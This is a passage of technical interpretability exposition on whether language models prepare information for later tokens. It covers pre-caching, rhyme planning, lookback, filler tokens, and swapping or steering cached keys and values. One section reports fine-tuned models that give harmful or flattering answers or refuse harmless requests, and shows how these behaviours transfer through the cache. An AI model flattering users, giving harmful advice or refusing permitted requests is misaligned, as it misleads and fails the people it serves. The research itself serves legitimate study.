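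Pal and colleagues compared two kinds of linear probe with a few fixed prompts, such as a request to say more about something, and with a trained prompt. The trained prompt was ten vectors, optimised separately for each layer to bring out the information in the inserted vector. It was the best method, predicting the word after next with more than 48% accuracy at some layers, compared with 20.1% for a baseline built from counts of word pairs. Its accuracy was highest in the middle layers, around layer 14 of 28, so later tokens still have about half the network to use that information. At that layer, when the last token was a lower-case word after a space, the trained prompt scored 51.9% and the better linear probe 26.4%. A linear probe can therefore miss much of the information that the model's own layers can extract.

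These figures probably overstate what a typical position holds, because Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next word correctly. Accuracy also rose with the model's confidence in that word, from 26% when confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. Accuracy was no better for names of several tokens, so the results do not come only from fixed names like "New York".

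### Pre-caching or breadcrumbs

During training, the model's prediction at "in" is scored only against "New", so it is not obvious why the vector there should contain anything about "York". Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, offer two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model computes information at one position that does not help predict the next word but helps later. Under breadcrumbs, the features that help predict the next word also happen to be useful later. Neither explanation requires conscious intent, since pre-caching can arise when training favours computation that reduces errors at later positions.

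Training can favour such computation because an error at position $j$ also adjusts the computation at earlier positions. If $\ell_j$ is the error at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as applied at position $i$, the total adjustment is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j > i$ reward the model for preparing information for later positions. Wu and colleagues removed these terms, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions, and the loss at the attending position still trains its key and value matrices. It can therefore learn what to extract from earlier vectors, but training does not reward it for storing anything there for later use.

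Wu and colleagues first built a task that is easier if the model prepares for later positions. At each position, a two-layer model received a random number $x$ and had to output either $x$ or, with probability $p$, the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. The easiest method is to compute each number's sine as it arrives, before it is needed, and add up the stored results later. The ordinary model apparently learned to do this, because a linear probe found the sine at each position after the first layer. The probe could not have computed the sine itself, since $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ have almost no linear relationship. For $p = 0.3$, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not far below the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero.

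Ordinary English gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained models with the design of GPT-2-small from scratch and measured their average prediction error, where lower is better:

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model got 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions, though it had no incentive to prepare for later ones. In another test, a new model read the ordinary model's stored states but had to predict only the next word. Its error was 3.26, so helping later positions raised the ordinary model's next-word error by only about 0.02. Breadcrumbs can therefore account for most of what this small model passes forward in ordinary prose.

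The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. These tests may understate preparation because the Pythia models started from checkpoints that had already undergone ordinary training, and the training texts were only 64 tokens long. On multiplication, even a small model benefited greatly from preparation. When multiplying two five-digit numbers, an ordinary model was 53 percentage points more accurate than a myopic one.

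Work on newer models also points to breadcrumbs in general text. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) scored how strongly each learned feature in Google's Gemma 2 was associated with pre-caching. Features with high scores contributed less to predicting words up to five positions ahead than features that directly helped predict the next word. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the computation before each output mainly concerned the next few tokens in models trained on artificial grammars, but held much more information about later tokens in models trained to find paths.

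### Rhymes at the line break

Planning ahead helps a model write rhyming verse, because the last word of a line has to fit a sound from the line before. In 2025, Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found that features for candidate rhymes, including "rabbit", were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had guessed that it wrote word by word with little forethought until the end of the line.

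They then changed those features by injecting either "rabbit" or "green" into 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. It also changed the words leading up to it, for example by introducing a meadow when the line had to end in "green". *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) points out that suppressing the planned word and injecting another worked only at the line break, several tokens before the rhyme. This makes it likely that the entry at the line break influenced the whole line and that the injection did more than force the last word.

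Results on open-weight models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) steered models by adding a direction associated with a rhyme to the internal vector at the line break. Steering worked better for a rhyme sound than for a particular word. Steering towards one word changed that word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition of planning, in which one internal representation must cause both the later word and the earlier words that lead up to it. For example, a model that is about to write "accountant" should choose "an" over "a" because of that word. The paper found such cases, but even large models seldom planned far ahead when writing couplets. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) likewise changed the final rhyme in models of 8 to 14 billion parameters by steering at the end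 of the first line, but the words in between did not seem to depend strongly on the new rhyme. When the unsteered models were given the words written under steering, they still produced the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

*Planning or Improvisation?* added the feature for a rhyme word throughout the line. The injected word appeared in 1,545 lines and was the first word in 1,540 of them, and the rhyme never changed. The feature seems to make the model write the word immediately rather than plan to end the line with it. This negative result covers only plans that use features of this kind.

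Ma and Rui's experiment shows most directly why a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe finds. In the largest models of three families, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B, a probe could predict the second line's rhyme word much better from the line break than from the positions after it. Ma and Rui then replaced the vector at the line break with one from a run whose first line had a different rhyme. The second line took on the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma, but almost never in the other two models. Replacing the vector at the last word of the first line, such as "fright", did change the rhyme in those two models.

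In Gemma, about five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 copy the rhyme information from "fright" to the line break, and later tokens read it from there. In Qwen and Llama, later tokens seem to read it directly from "fright", although the line break also holds the information. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%, but the contrast between the models is clear. Llama is more than twice Gemma's size, so scale alone does not explain the difference. The steering results for 8- to 14-billion-parameter models may not conflict with these findings, because steering at the end of the first line can act on the rhyme word itself.

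### Filler tokens

A meaningless filler token gives a model a chance to prepare for later tokens, because predicting the next piece of filler takes little computation. Wu and colleagues tested this by training small models to multiply numbers of up to five digits. They wrote the digits in reverse and padded each number with zeros, to five digits for some models and ten for others. With padding to five digits, 73 became "3 7 0 0 0".

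The ordinary models did better with longer padding, but with myopic training, accuracy on two five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary model learned to do useful computation at the padding zeros. Myopic training did not reward this, and the longer input made the relevant digits harder to find.

In the knockout experiments, however, Qwen3-235B still gained from filler when the filler positions had no access to the problem. Better answers after filler therefore do not by themselves show that a model used the extra positions to prepare its answer.

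### How a later position finds what it needs

A later token can read a stored result only if its query matches the result's key. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced how a model makes this match. In a lookback, the model makes two copies of the same reference information. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside the payload, which is the content to retrieve. The other copy, the pointer, sits at a later token. The pointer forms the query and the address forms the key. When the query and key match, attention brings the payload forward as part of the value.

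In a story of the kind they used, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, the answer takes shape as follows:

| Layers | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | Marks Carla as the second character and the cup as the second object |
| 33–38 | Stores copies of both marks at "coffee" as an address, with the payload "second drink" |
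| By 34 | Places copies of the marks for Carla and the cup at the last token of the prompt, as a pointer |
| 34–52 | Holds "second drink" at the last token, after the pointer has found the address |
| 52–56 | Uses "second drink" as a new pointer, which retrieves the word "coffee" |

The model therefore looks back twice. It retrieves which drink to look for before it retrieves the drink itself.

To check this, Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and has tea. They copied the vector at the last token of the second story into the run on the original story. If that vector held the answer, the model should output "tea". If it held only the reference "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and output "beer", which is not the correct answer to either question. With vectors from layers 34 to 52, the answer changed to "beer".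 With vectors from layers above 56, it changed to "tea" in all 80 test cases. This is strong evidence that the last token first holds a reference and only later the word, at least in short stories with this fixed structure.

Lookback also complicates experiments that alter one position at a time. In other stories, a sentence said that one character could see what the other did. Between layers 24 and 31, replacing the vectors in both that sentence and the question changed the answer, but replacing only one set did not, probably because the pointer then no longer matched its address. Someone who changed only the earlier position could wrongly conclude that the model did not use the information there.

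Qin and colleagues found a similar arrangement in the family stories. Some cached pairs have a name in the key and that person's place in the family in the value, and others have the reverse. To find Beth's mother, the model can go from "Beth" to her place in the family, then to her mother's place, and then to the name "Alice".

### Telling preparation from by-product

Lookback appears to be preparation, because marking coffee as the second drink seems to contribute little to predicting the word after it. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the model stores addresses because it cannot know which question will follow. But the marks may also help with predictions inside the story, such as who acts next, in which case they would be breadcrumbs. Qin and colleagues found that models mostly do not work out relationships in advance. In the family stories, the models store each stated link separately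 and generally combine the links only when a question requires it.

Comparing ordinary and myopic models of the same size would distinguish the two readings more directly. If a myopic model still marked the order of the drinks or held the rhyme at the line break, preparation would not be needed to explain that result. Wu and colleagues ran this comparison only on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, far smaller than the models that produced the rhyme and lookback results.

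An experimenter could also intervene on an existing model by removing the rhyme information from the line break and measuring the effect on the next word and the rhyme. If only the rhyme changed, the information would have served a later position, which would favour pre-caching. If both changed, the result would be ambiguous, since a model that plans its line may choose its first word to suit the rhyme.

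The evidence so far suggests that most of the information passed forward in ordinary prose is a by-product of predicting the next word, and that models also prepare information for later words when a task rewards it. The runner-up "puppy" is a by-product on either reading, because the model computes it to predict the word after "a". Once "dog" is in the text, making the runner-up easy to find does little to reduce the training loss. A probe might therefore recover "puppy" from the position of "a" even if no later token forms a query that retrieves it.

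## Swapping and editing cached keys and values

Cache patching tests whether later tokens use information that a probe has found. Researchers replace a cache entry with the corresponding one from another run and let the model continue. Unlike attention knockout, which hides everything at a position, patching changes only what differs between the two runs.

### How a swap works

Suppose a prompt gives the secret code "ER", continues with other text and ends by asking for the code. The experimenter writes a second prompt that is identical except that the code is "TX", which is also one token. The run that receives cache entries is the recipient, and the run that supplies them is the donor.

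1. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts, stops before the last token and saves both caches.
2. The software copies the chosen entries from the donor's cache into a fresh copy of the recipient's cache. The experimenter can choose one position, a few layers, or only the keys or values.
3. The model processes the last token with the altered cache and writes its answer.
4. The experimenter compares this answer with those of the two unaltered runs.

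The swap has to happen before the model processes the last token, because the model reads the cache for each token only while processing that token. If copying the entry at the code's position changes the answer from "ER" to "TX", the model used something stored there when processing later tokens. If the answer stays "ER", the entries for the tokens in between may already contain information about the code, since they still come from the recipient.

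Many swaps change the probabilities without changing the answer. To measure this, let $m$ be the logarithm of the probability of "ER" divided by that of "TX". The share of the difference that the swap carries over is

$$\text{share} = \frac{m_{\text{recipient}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{recipient}} - m_{\text{donor}}}$$

which is 0 if the swap does nothing and 1 if the recipient ends up with the donor's value of $m$.

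Two kinds of swap should change nothing, so they can be used to catch mistakes in the software. One is a self-swap, which copies the recipient's own entries back into its cache. The other swaps an entry that is identical in both runs, such as one before the code. As a further precaution, *Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives* (2026) started every run from an independent copy of the original cache so that one swap could not affect the next. It also tested keys alone, values alone and both together for each of eight passages in 32 pairs of prompts.

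Swapping cached entries between an edited run and a normal run can test two things. Copying edited entries into the normal run tests whether they are enough to produce the edit's effect. Copying normal entries into the edited run tests whether the effect depends on the edited ones. The results can differ. If two layers hold the same information and either is enough, copying one layer's edited entries into the normal run produces the effect, but restoring that layer's normal entries in the edited run does not remove it.

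### From one neuron to the second digit

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, used swaps to follow a small change from one token to the next. They asked Alibaba's Qwen3-4B to "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." Any integer in the range is a correct answer, so an edit can change the model's choice without making it wrong. Huang and Liu number the model's 36 layers from 0 to 35.

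At the last token before the answer, Huang and Liu raised the activation of one MLP neuron in layer 29 from −9.86 to −8.04. The model answered 17 without the edit and 15 with it. It writes numbers one digit at a time, so it wrote "1" first in both runs. They removed the edit before the model processed that "1".

At that point, the two runs had the same text and weights, and nothing was altering the model's activations. Yet without the edit, 7 was about 1.5 times as likely as 5 to be the second digit (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities was +0.390), whereas with the edit, 5 was slightly more likely (−0.030).

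Only a small part of the cache could carry this difference. Layer 29 stores its keys and values before its MLP runs, so an edit to that MLP can change only the entries in layers 30 to 35, and only at the position of the edit. Huang and Liu confirmed this from the saved numbers. They then swapped these entries between the two runs just before the model processed the "1":

| Keys and values copied from the other run | Unedited run | Edited run |
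|---|---|---|
| None | +0.390, answers 17 | −0.030, answers 15 |
| Layers 30 to 35 | −0.030, answers 15 | +0.390, answers 17 |
| Layers 32 and 33 | +0.104, answers 17 | +0.257, answers 17 |

Self-swaps and swaps at the unchanged position just before the edit had no effect. Swapping all six layers reproduced the other run's probabilities and answer exactly. This was expected from the architecture, since these entries were the only difference between the runs, and Huang and Liu treat it as a check that the method works.

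In the partial swaps, layers 32 and 33 accounted for about 68% of the difference in both directions, more than layers 30 and 31 or layers 34 and 35. Copying the normal entries for layers 32 and 33 into the edited run restored the answer 17, but copying the edited entries into the normal run did not make it answer 15. The two shifts were the same size, but only the first changed the answer because the edited run was 0.030 from a tie and the normal run was 0.390 from one.

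### What the text does not contain

In the experiment, a later token used something that was not in the text. Both runs contained the same words, so anyone who rebuilt the cache from those words would get the unedited version and predict 17. The model wrote 15 because its attention at the "1" read keys and values that no longer matched the text.

This rules out the explanation that the model worked out its second digit from the words alone. Information from an earlier computation can therefore reach a later token without passing through the emitted token. In the terms used earlier, the information was present, readable and used. Nobody asked the model whether it noticed the edit, which would be a separate test.

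But the change of answer comes from one near-tied prompt in one model. Huang and Liu tested 199 combinations of prompt and edit, and only this one changed which number was most likely. They then chose it for the detailed study. Before any edit, the model gave 17 a probability of 60% and 15 a probability of 40%. In the other 17 prompts, the likelier of the two numbers was at least 20 times as likely as the other, and typically hundreds of millions of times as likely.

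The same edit had an effect of similar size on other prompts but did not change their answers. For "Select a single integer from 1 through 30, inclusive.", a 5% stronger edit lowered the score for 7 against 5 from 10.93 to 10.57. Huang and Liu then wrote 12 new prompts, but only one met their conditions, which included the model answering 17 without any edit. On that prompt, the score fell from 5.85 to 5.44, and the model still answered 17. The edit's influence on the next digit therefore seems to carry over to some other wordings, but the switch to 15 needed a near tie between 7 and 5.

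The original prompt also shows why a change of answer is a poor measure of a component's importance. Huang and Liu copied the output of one attention head in layer 33 into the fully edited run, taking it from a run in which only the values of layers 32 and 33 were normal. This raised the score by 0.153 and restored the answer 17. Copying the outputs of the layer's other 31 heads raised the score by only 0.034, but it also restored 17 because the edited run was so close to the tie.

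The single head's larger effect came mostly from later processing. The changes to the two sets of outputs were about equally large and had almost the same direct influence on the choice between 7 and 5. When Huang and Liu held the outputs of the MLPs in layers 34 and 35 fixed, the effects were nearly equal, at 0.033 and 0.031. A swap therefore measures the combined effect of an entry and the layers that process it afterwards.

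### Keys and values do different work

Huang and Liu also swapped the keys and values of layers 32 and 33 separately. Swapping only the values accounted for about 54% of the difference between the runs, and swapping only the keys accounted for about 14%. These add up to the 68% from swapping both, which suggests that keys and values contributed mostly independently here.

This fits the different roles of keys and values, but the keys still mattered. Huang and Liu had decided in advance to call values dominant only if they reproduced at least 80% of the joint effect in both directions, and the result fell just short. Swapping keys and values separately also doesn't cleanly distinguish where a token attends from what it receives, because either swap changes the residual stream and therefore the queries in later layers.

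*SCIT* (2026) found a sharper division between keys and values in small models that reason in internal vectors instead of written words. In models the size of GPT-2, swapping values in the middle-to-late layers transferred the answer from one problem to another, while swapping keys had little effect. Copying only the current internal vector also had little effect, so most of the information was in the cached values. Randomly corrupting those values damaged the original answer. The pattern changed or failed in some larger models and on other tasks, so the relevant layers have to be identified separately for each model.

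### Swapping what the model computed at meaningless tokens

Huang and Liu had to edit a neuron to get two different caches from the same words. Experimenters can avoid that edit by swapping cache entries between two prompts at positions where the tokens match but the earlier text differs.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) did this with filler in *Reading Between the Dots*, using DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, two very large open-weight models. DeepSeek V3 correctly answered 54% of questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" without filler, and about 72% with a hundred or more filler items, such as dots, between the question and the answer.

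The swap experiment used 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. The swap copied the keys and values at the dots from one run (the donor) into the other (the recipient) and left the rest of the cache alone. The dots are the same in both prompts, so their entries differ only in what the model computed from the earlier text. With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the recipient's ranking of possible next tokens. In 13% of cases, the recipient gave the donor's answer.

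The effect was similar on systems of equations, where the model had to calculate the intermediate value instead of recalling a fact. The donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th place. The swap changed the recipient's answer in about 35% of cases but produced the donor's answer in only 6%. One possible reason for the low rate of donor answers is that the recipient could still read its own question directly, and the swapped entries conflicted with it.

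A swap that only damaged the cache could also change answers, but it probably wouldn't favour the donor's answer so consistently. So the rankings are good evidence that the dots held information about the particular question and that later tokens used it. Filler may also help in other ways, since Qwen3-235B gained from it even when it could not read the question.

### Giving one model another model's cache

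Two models with the same architecture but different weights also produce different caches from the same text. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) used this difference to locate the effects of fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrow set of examples. If a fine-tuned model answers in German, for example, the change could come from how it processes the prompt or how it chooses each word of the answer. Loos and Eberle fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks and swapped caches between each fine-tuned model and the base model it came from.

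| What the training taught | Base model with the fine-tuned model's cache | Fine-tuned model with the base model's cache |
|---|---|---|
| Habits, such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests | Mostly shows the behaviour | Mostly loses it |
| Tendencies, such as giving harmful or flattering answers | Often shows it, usually less strongly | Mostly loses it |
| Skills, such as extracting data into a set format | Mostly lacks it | Mostly keeps it |

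The base model could write German but had not been trained to always answer in it. It still mostly answered in German when it read keys and values that the fine-tuned model had computed from the same prompt. The tendencies were weaker than in the fine-tuned model. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers in 7.2% of tests. The base model gave harmful answers in 0% of tests with its own cache and in 4.8% when it read the fine-tuned model's entries for the prompt and the answer so far.

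A few positions accounted for most of the effect, particularly the system prompt and the markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer. For the harmful and flattering tendencies, the last token of the prompt made a large difference. Tokens like these are the same in every training example, which may be why fine-tuning tends to store a general behaviour there. Loos and Eberle suggest that the training works somewhat like a steering signal in the prompt's cached entries that activates something the base model can already do. This would also explain why skills did not transfer, since they depend more on the new weights.

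The result depends on how the models were trained. Loos and Eberle mainly used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the original weights. With higher learning rates, or when training changed all the weights, the fine-tuned models relied less on their own caches. Swaps can also make a model's output degenerate. On one skill, converting requests into structured commands, 17% to 41% of answers became repetitive loops when the base model supplied the whole cache. The loss of that skill could partly reflect damage from the swap, so counting such loops is a useful check in any swap experiment.

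### Steering through the cache

An experimenter can also add a fixed vector to a cached entry instead of copying one from another run. This is a form of steering, which usually means adding a vector to the residual stream at every new token. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) edited the cache only once, before the answer began, to make small models reason step by step.

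They first built pairs of prompts with the same example questions. In one version, the examples included worked reasoning, and in the other only the answers. They ran the model on both and took the keys and values at the last token in every layer. For the values of layer $l$, the steering vector is the average difference over $N$ pairs:

$$S_l^v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(v_l(p_n^+) - v_l(p_n^-)\right), \qquad v_l^{*} = v_l + c^v S_l^v$$

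Here $p_n^+$ is the prompt with reasoning, $p_n^-$ is the one without, and $c^v$ sets the strength. The formula for the keys is the same, but with strength $c^k$. Because both prompts in a pair contain the same question, much of what is specific to that question cancels out, and the average mostly reflects the presence of reasoning.

For a new question, the model processes the whole prompt. The software then adds the vectors to the cache entries at the last token's position in every layer, and the model generates its answer with no further edits. Belitsky and colleagues had to append a neutral token, such as a newline, because otherwise the model would have chosen the first word of its answer before the cache was edited.

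They tested six models of 360 million to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, covering science questions (ARC), school mathematics (GSM8K), common sense (CSQA) and everyday physics (PIQA):

| Benchmark | Models that improved, greedy decoding | Average change in accuracy, greedy decoding | Models that improved, random sampling | Models that did better than with a "think step by step" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
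| ARC | 6 of 6 | +2.6 points | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| GSM8K | 4 of 6 | +0.1 points | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| CSQA | 5 of 6 | +1.0 points | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| PIQA | 5 of 6 | +1.6 points | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The gains in accuracy are mostly small, and adding a sentence to the prompt worked about as well overall. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 improved from 66.2% to 73.6% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while the added sentence lowered its score to 62.7%.

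The edit changed the form of the answers much more than their accuracy. It raised the average length of Llama-3.2-1B's answers from 122 tokens to 291, while the added sentence raised it to 162. Longer reasoning sometimes led a model to a wrong answer. Asked how the first windscreen wiper helped people, the unsteered model correctly chose safer driving in bad weather. The steered model reasoned that the wiper reduced stopping and starting, and picked a wrong option.

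Belitsky and colleagues also made a vector for each of five styles of reasoning and tested them on 20 questions with the smallest model. The answers followed the intended style 95% of the time for numbered steps and for chains of cause and effect, but only 15% of the time for a rarer format that labelled each premise in brackets. In another style, half of the answers repeated the opening label "Strategy:" in a loop. Steering apparently worked much better for selecting a style the model already knew than for producing an unfamiliar one.

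### Why edited keys cause trouble

Although the method edits both keys and values, Belitsky and colleagues set the strength of the key edits to zero in almost all their final settings. A result in *Knowledge Packs* (Pustovit, 2026) suggests why. Pustovit tried to steer two models towards code that checks for errors, using the difference between caches computed from good and bad examples. In Qwen3-8B, only 27% of the output was valid code when he added this difference to both keys and values, but all of it was valid when he added it only to the values at the same strength.

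Pustovit attributes the failure to the position code in the keys. Many models mark a token's position by rotating its key:

$$k_i = R(i)\,(x_i W_K), \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

The rotation $R(i)$ applied to a key depends on its position $i$, and values are not rotated. Suppose a key has two numbers and turns by 30 degrees per position. A token whose key is (1, 0) before rotation has the key (0, 1) at position 3 and (−1, 0) at position 6. Subtracting the second key from the first gives (1, 1). Adding that difference to a third key changes which queries match it, even though the two tokens have identical content. Their values would be equal, so the difference between the values would be zero.

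In real models, different pairs of numbers rotate at different speeds, but the problem is the same. It doesn't affect swaps between runs at the same position, because the donor's key already has the right rotation. Small edits to keys can also be harmless. In Belitsky and colleagues' tests with one of the smallest models, key strengths of up to 0.4 made little difference to accuracy. An experimenter might avoid the problem by undoing the rotation before subtracting, but Pustovit did not test this.

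Editing values led models to write more careful code, but putting the example code in the prompt worked better. On 15 coding tasks, Pustovit scored the code from 0 to 9 for careful habits such as checking inputs. Editing raised the score of Qwen3-8B from 0.60 to 1.93 at a strength of 2, and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 1.47 to 2.47 at a strength of 1.5. With the example code in the prompt, the scores were 3.67 and 3.80. At a strength of 3, only 20% of the output from Qwen3-8B was valid code, while Llama-3.1-8B still wrote valid code.

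The effect came almost entirely from the middle third of the layers. Editing the values in only those 12 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers gave the same score as editing all of them, and editing the last third did almost nothing. Huang and Liu found a clear effect from late layers, but they edited a neuron in layer 29, so only cache entries in later layers could change, and they measured a choice between two digits. A change in coding style probably needs more processing than the few layers left after a late edit allow.

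Valid output is also a weak test of whether an edit has damaged the cache. Pustovit stored the facts needed to answer 200 questions in the cache of Qwen3-8B and steered the values towards a formal style. Accuracy stayed at about 73% up to a strength of 0.7. At a strength of 2, which had left all the code valid, the model still wrote answers, but accuracy fell to 40.5%.

### Whether edited states resemble natural ones

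Pustovit says that no text produces the steered cache. This is almost certainly true if the match must be exact, since a chosen set of added numbers is very unlikely to give the same cache the model would compute from some other text. But most experiments don't need an exact match. Rounding also produces slightly different caches, usually without changing the answer. The important question is whether the edit leads the later layers to do something they would not do in ordinary use.

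Editing a cached vector can put the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary runs, even if each changed number looks normal. Suppose two numbers in a vector always rise and fall together, so that ordinary runs give (1, 1), (2, 2) or (3, 3). If an experimenter copies only the first number from (3, 3) into (1, 1), the result is (3, 1). Both numbers are common, but the combination never occurs. A later neuron that responds to the difference between them would be inactive in every ordinary run and active in this one. The experiment would then measure the effect of a neuron that the model doesn't normally use for this task.

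*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common ways of editing internal vectors push them outside their natural range, but argues that this can be harmless if the later layers treat the edited vector like an ordinary one. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts that one group showed that patching part of a vector can mislead by succeeding through a normally dormant pathway, while another disputed how common this is. It also cites work showing that results become harder to interpret as the patched vector moves further from the original, which favours small swaps and weak edits.

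One way to detect unusual combinations is to record the vector on many ordinary texts and measure how far the edited vector is from them, taking into account which numbers vary together. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models, uses the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

Here $a$ is the edited vector, $\mu$ is the average of the ordinary vectors, and $\Sigma$ describes how their numbers vary together. Suppose the average is (2, 2), each number has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The vectors (3, 3) and (3, 1) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but $D$ is about 1 for (3, 3) and about 14 for (3, 1). By default, the library flags vectors with $D$ above 2. A fixed limit suits short vectors best, because $D$ grows with length even for ordinary vectors and is typically about 11 for one with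 128 numbers.

Simpler checks can miss the problem. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared edited vectors in Google's Gemma 3 with the originals. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, stayed above 0.99, and the lengths changed by no more than about 10%. The paper concludes that the edits stayed within natural variation. But most pairs of unedited vectors from different trials had a similarity of at least 0.997, so a similarity of 0.99 would be unusual there. The results of such a check need to be compared with the natural range, and even then they cover only the vector's overall direction and length.

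Swapping entries between ordinary runs reduces the problem of artificial states but doesn't remove it. When Brauer and colleagues copied the entries at the dots, every copied key and value came from a real run, but the combination of one question's dots with another question's words was still artificial. Huang and Liu acknowledge the same limit for their partly edited caches and say that nobody has tested whether such states occur naturally.

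Even an edit that stays close to natural states may not show how the model normally makes a choice. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) points out that different internal edits can produce the same behaviour, so a successful steering vector need not match anything the model uses.

Huang and Liu tested this for their number-choosing neurons. They gave the model's neuron the value it had taken under a different instruction or after a different earlier number, then measured how far the model's choices moved towards those of the other prompt, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (a complete match). In one comparison of instructions, three related Qwen models scored 0.009, 0.017 and 0.001. But replacing all the keys and values stored at an earlier number gave scores of 0.75 and 0.90 in a separate test of how the model completed its next number.

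The tests used different prompts and measures, so their scores are not directly comparable, and the cache swaps covered only 16 cases. Still, the neuron that could push the model from 17 to 15 seems to carry little of the influence that an instruction or an earlier number normally has on the model's choice. The earlier number's cached entries carry much more of that influence, at least when the model is completing a number whose first digit is fixed.

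## Testing whether a model keeps an unspoken choice

The neuron edit in Qwen3-4B showed that the cache can carry a preference for one number over another even when nothing in the text reveals it. The experimenters created that preference, so researchers use a guessing game to test whether a model can do something similar unaided. They ask the model to think of a number, a word or an object without writing it down. Once the model replies that it has one in mind, they ask it questions about its choice.

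### What a kept choice could be

Suppose a user asks a model to silently pick a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". The text determines the cache, so the cache after "DONE" is the same in every run and can't hold 3 in one run and 8 in the next. Unlike a person, the model can pick a different number in a new run only if the text differs, for example if it replies "Got it" in one run and "Okay, ready" in another.

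*Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a chatbot that claims to have picked rock, paper or scissors. The paper argues that if the chatbot had picked one, the probabilities of the three answers should collapse onto that option. The paper also requires a "thought" to be something that the visible input does not determine. The visible input does determine an unedited cache, so under this definition the architecture rules out a thought without any test.

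The model could still be making a weaker kind of choice. The words before "DONE" may already give it a leaning, say towards 7, that it reads consistently when answering later questions. It would then pick 7 in every run, and a user who did not know this would notice nothing wrong.

A test for such a choice has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probabilities of the answers | Cache entries from before the question |
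|---|---|---|
| No choice formed | Spread over several options, or the favourite changes with the question | A probe finds no option that stands out |
| A choice formed but not read later | May look the same as with no choice | A probe finds an option, but later answers don't follow it |
| A choice read but changed by sampling | One option stays ahead, but the program sometimes draws another | A probe finds the favourite, and swapping the entries changes it |
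| A consistent choice | One option has nearly all the probability, however the user asks | The same |

If a service does not reveal its probabilities, an experimenter can estimate them by asking the same question many times from the same point in the conversation. The repeated answers distinguish a weak leaning from a strong one that sampling occasionally overrides. The difference matters for strict tests, because a model with a strong leaning that answers each yes/no question correctly 90% of the time gets five in a row right only 59% of the time.

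A model could also answer consistently by recomputing its preference for 7 each time someone asks. To test for a stored choice, an experimenter could use two lists that lead the model to favour different positions. If later tokens read the choice from the keys and values at "DONE", copying these from one run into the other should change the favourite.

### Twenty questions

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, used the game of twenty questions to argue that a chatbot does not commit to an object. In their account, the model produces each answer to fit the previous ones, and every object consistent with the answers remains possible until the end. If the user gives up and asks for the object, the model names one that fits. If the user regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which a player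 who had settled on an object at the start would not do.

Shanahan and colleagues describe this behaviour without counting how often it occurs. One regenerated reply that names a different object is weak evidence, because a model that gave "cat" a probability of 95% would name something else about once in 20 tries. Many regenerated replies spread over several objects would support their account much better. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the argument into a classroom exercise and compares it to a "surprise" version of the game described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which the object emerges from the questions.

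Consistent answers are also weak evidence that the model has made a choice. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) includes a benchmark version of the game in which the model is supposed to pick a word from a fixed set and loses as soon as it contradicts itself. A model could win without ever choosing a word by checking each new answer against the earlier ones, which are all in the text.

### Adding up the yeses

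Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, turned the game into a calculation. The prompt asks a model to think of a whole number from 1 to $n$, and a scripted reply confirms that it has. The experimenter then asks whether the number is 1, and in separate conversations whether it is 2, 3 and so on. If the model has exactly one number in mind and answers truthfully, the probabilities of "yes" must add up to 1:

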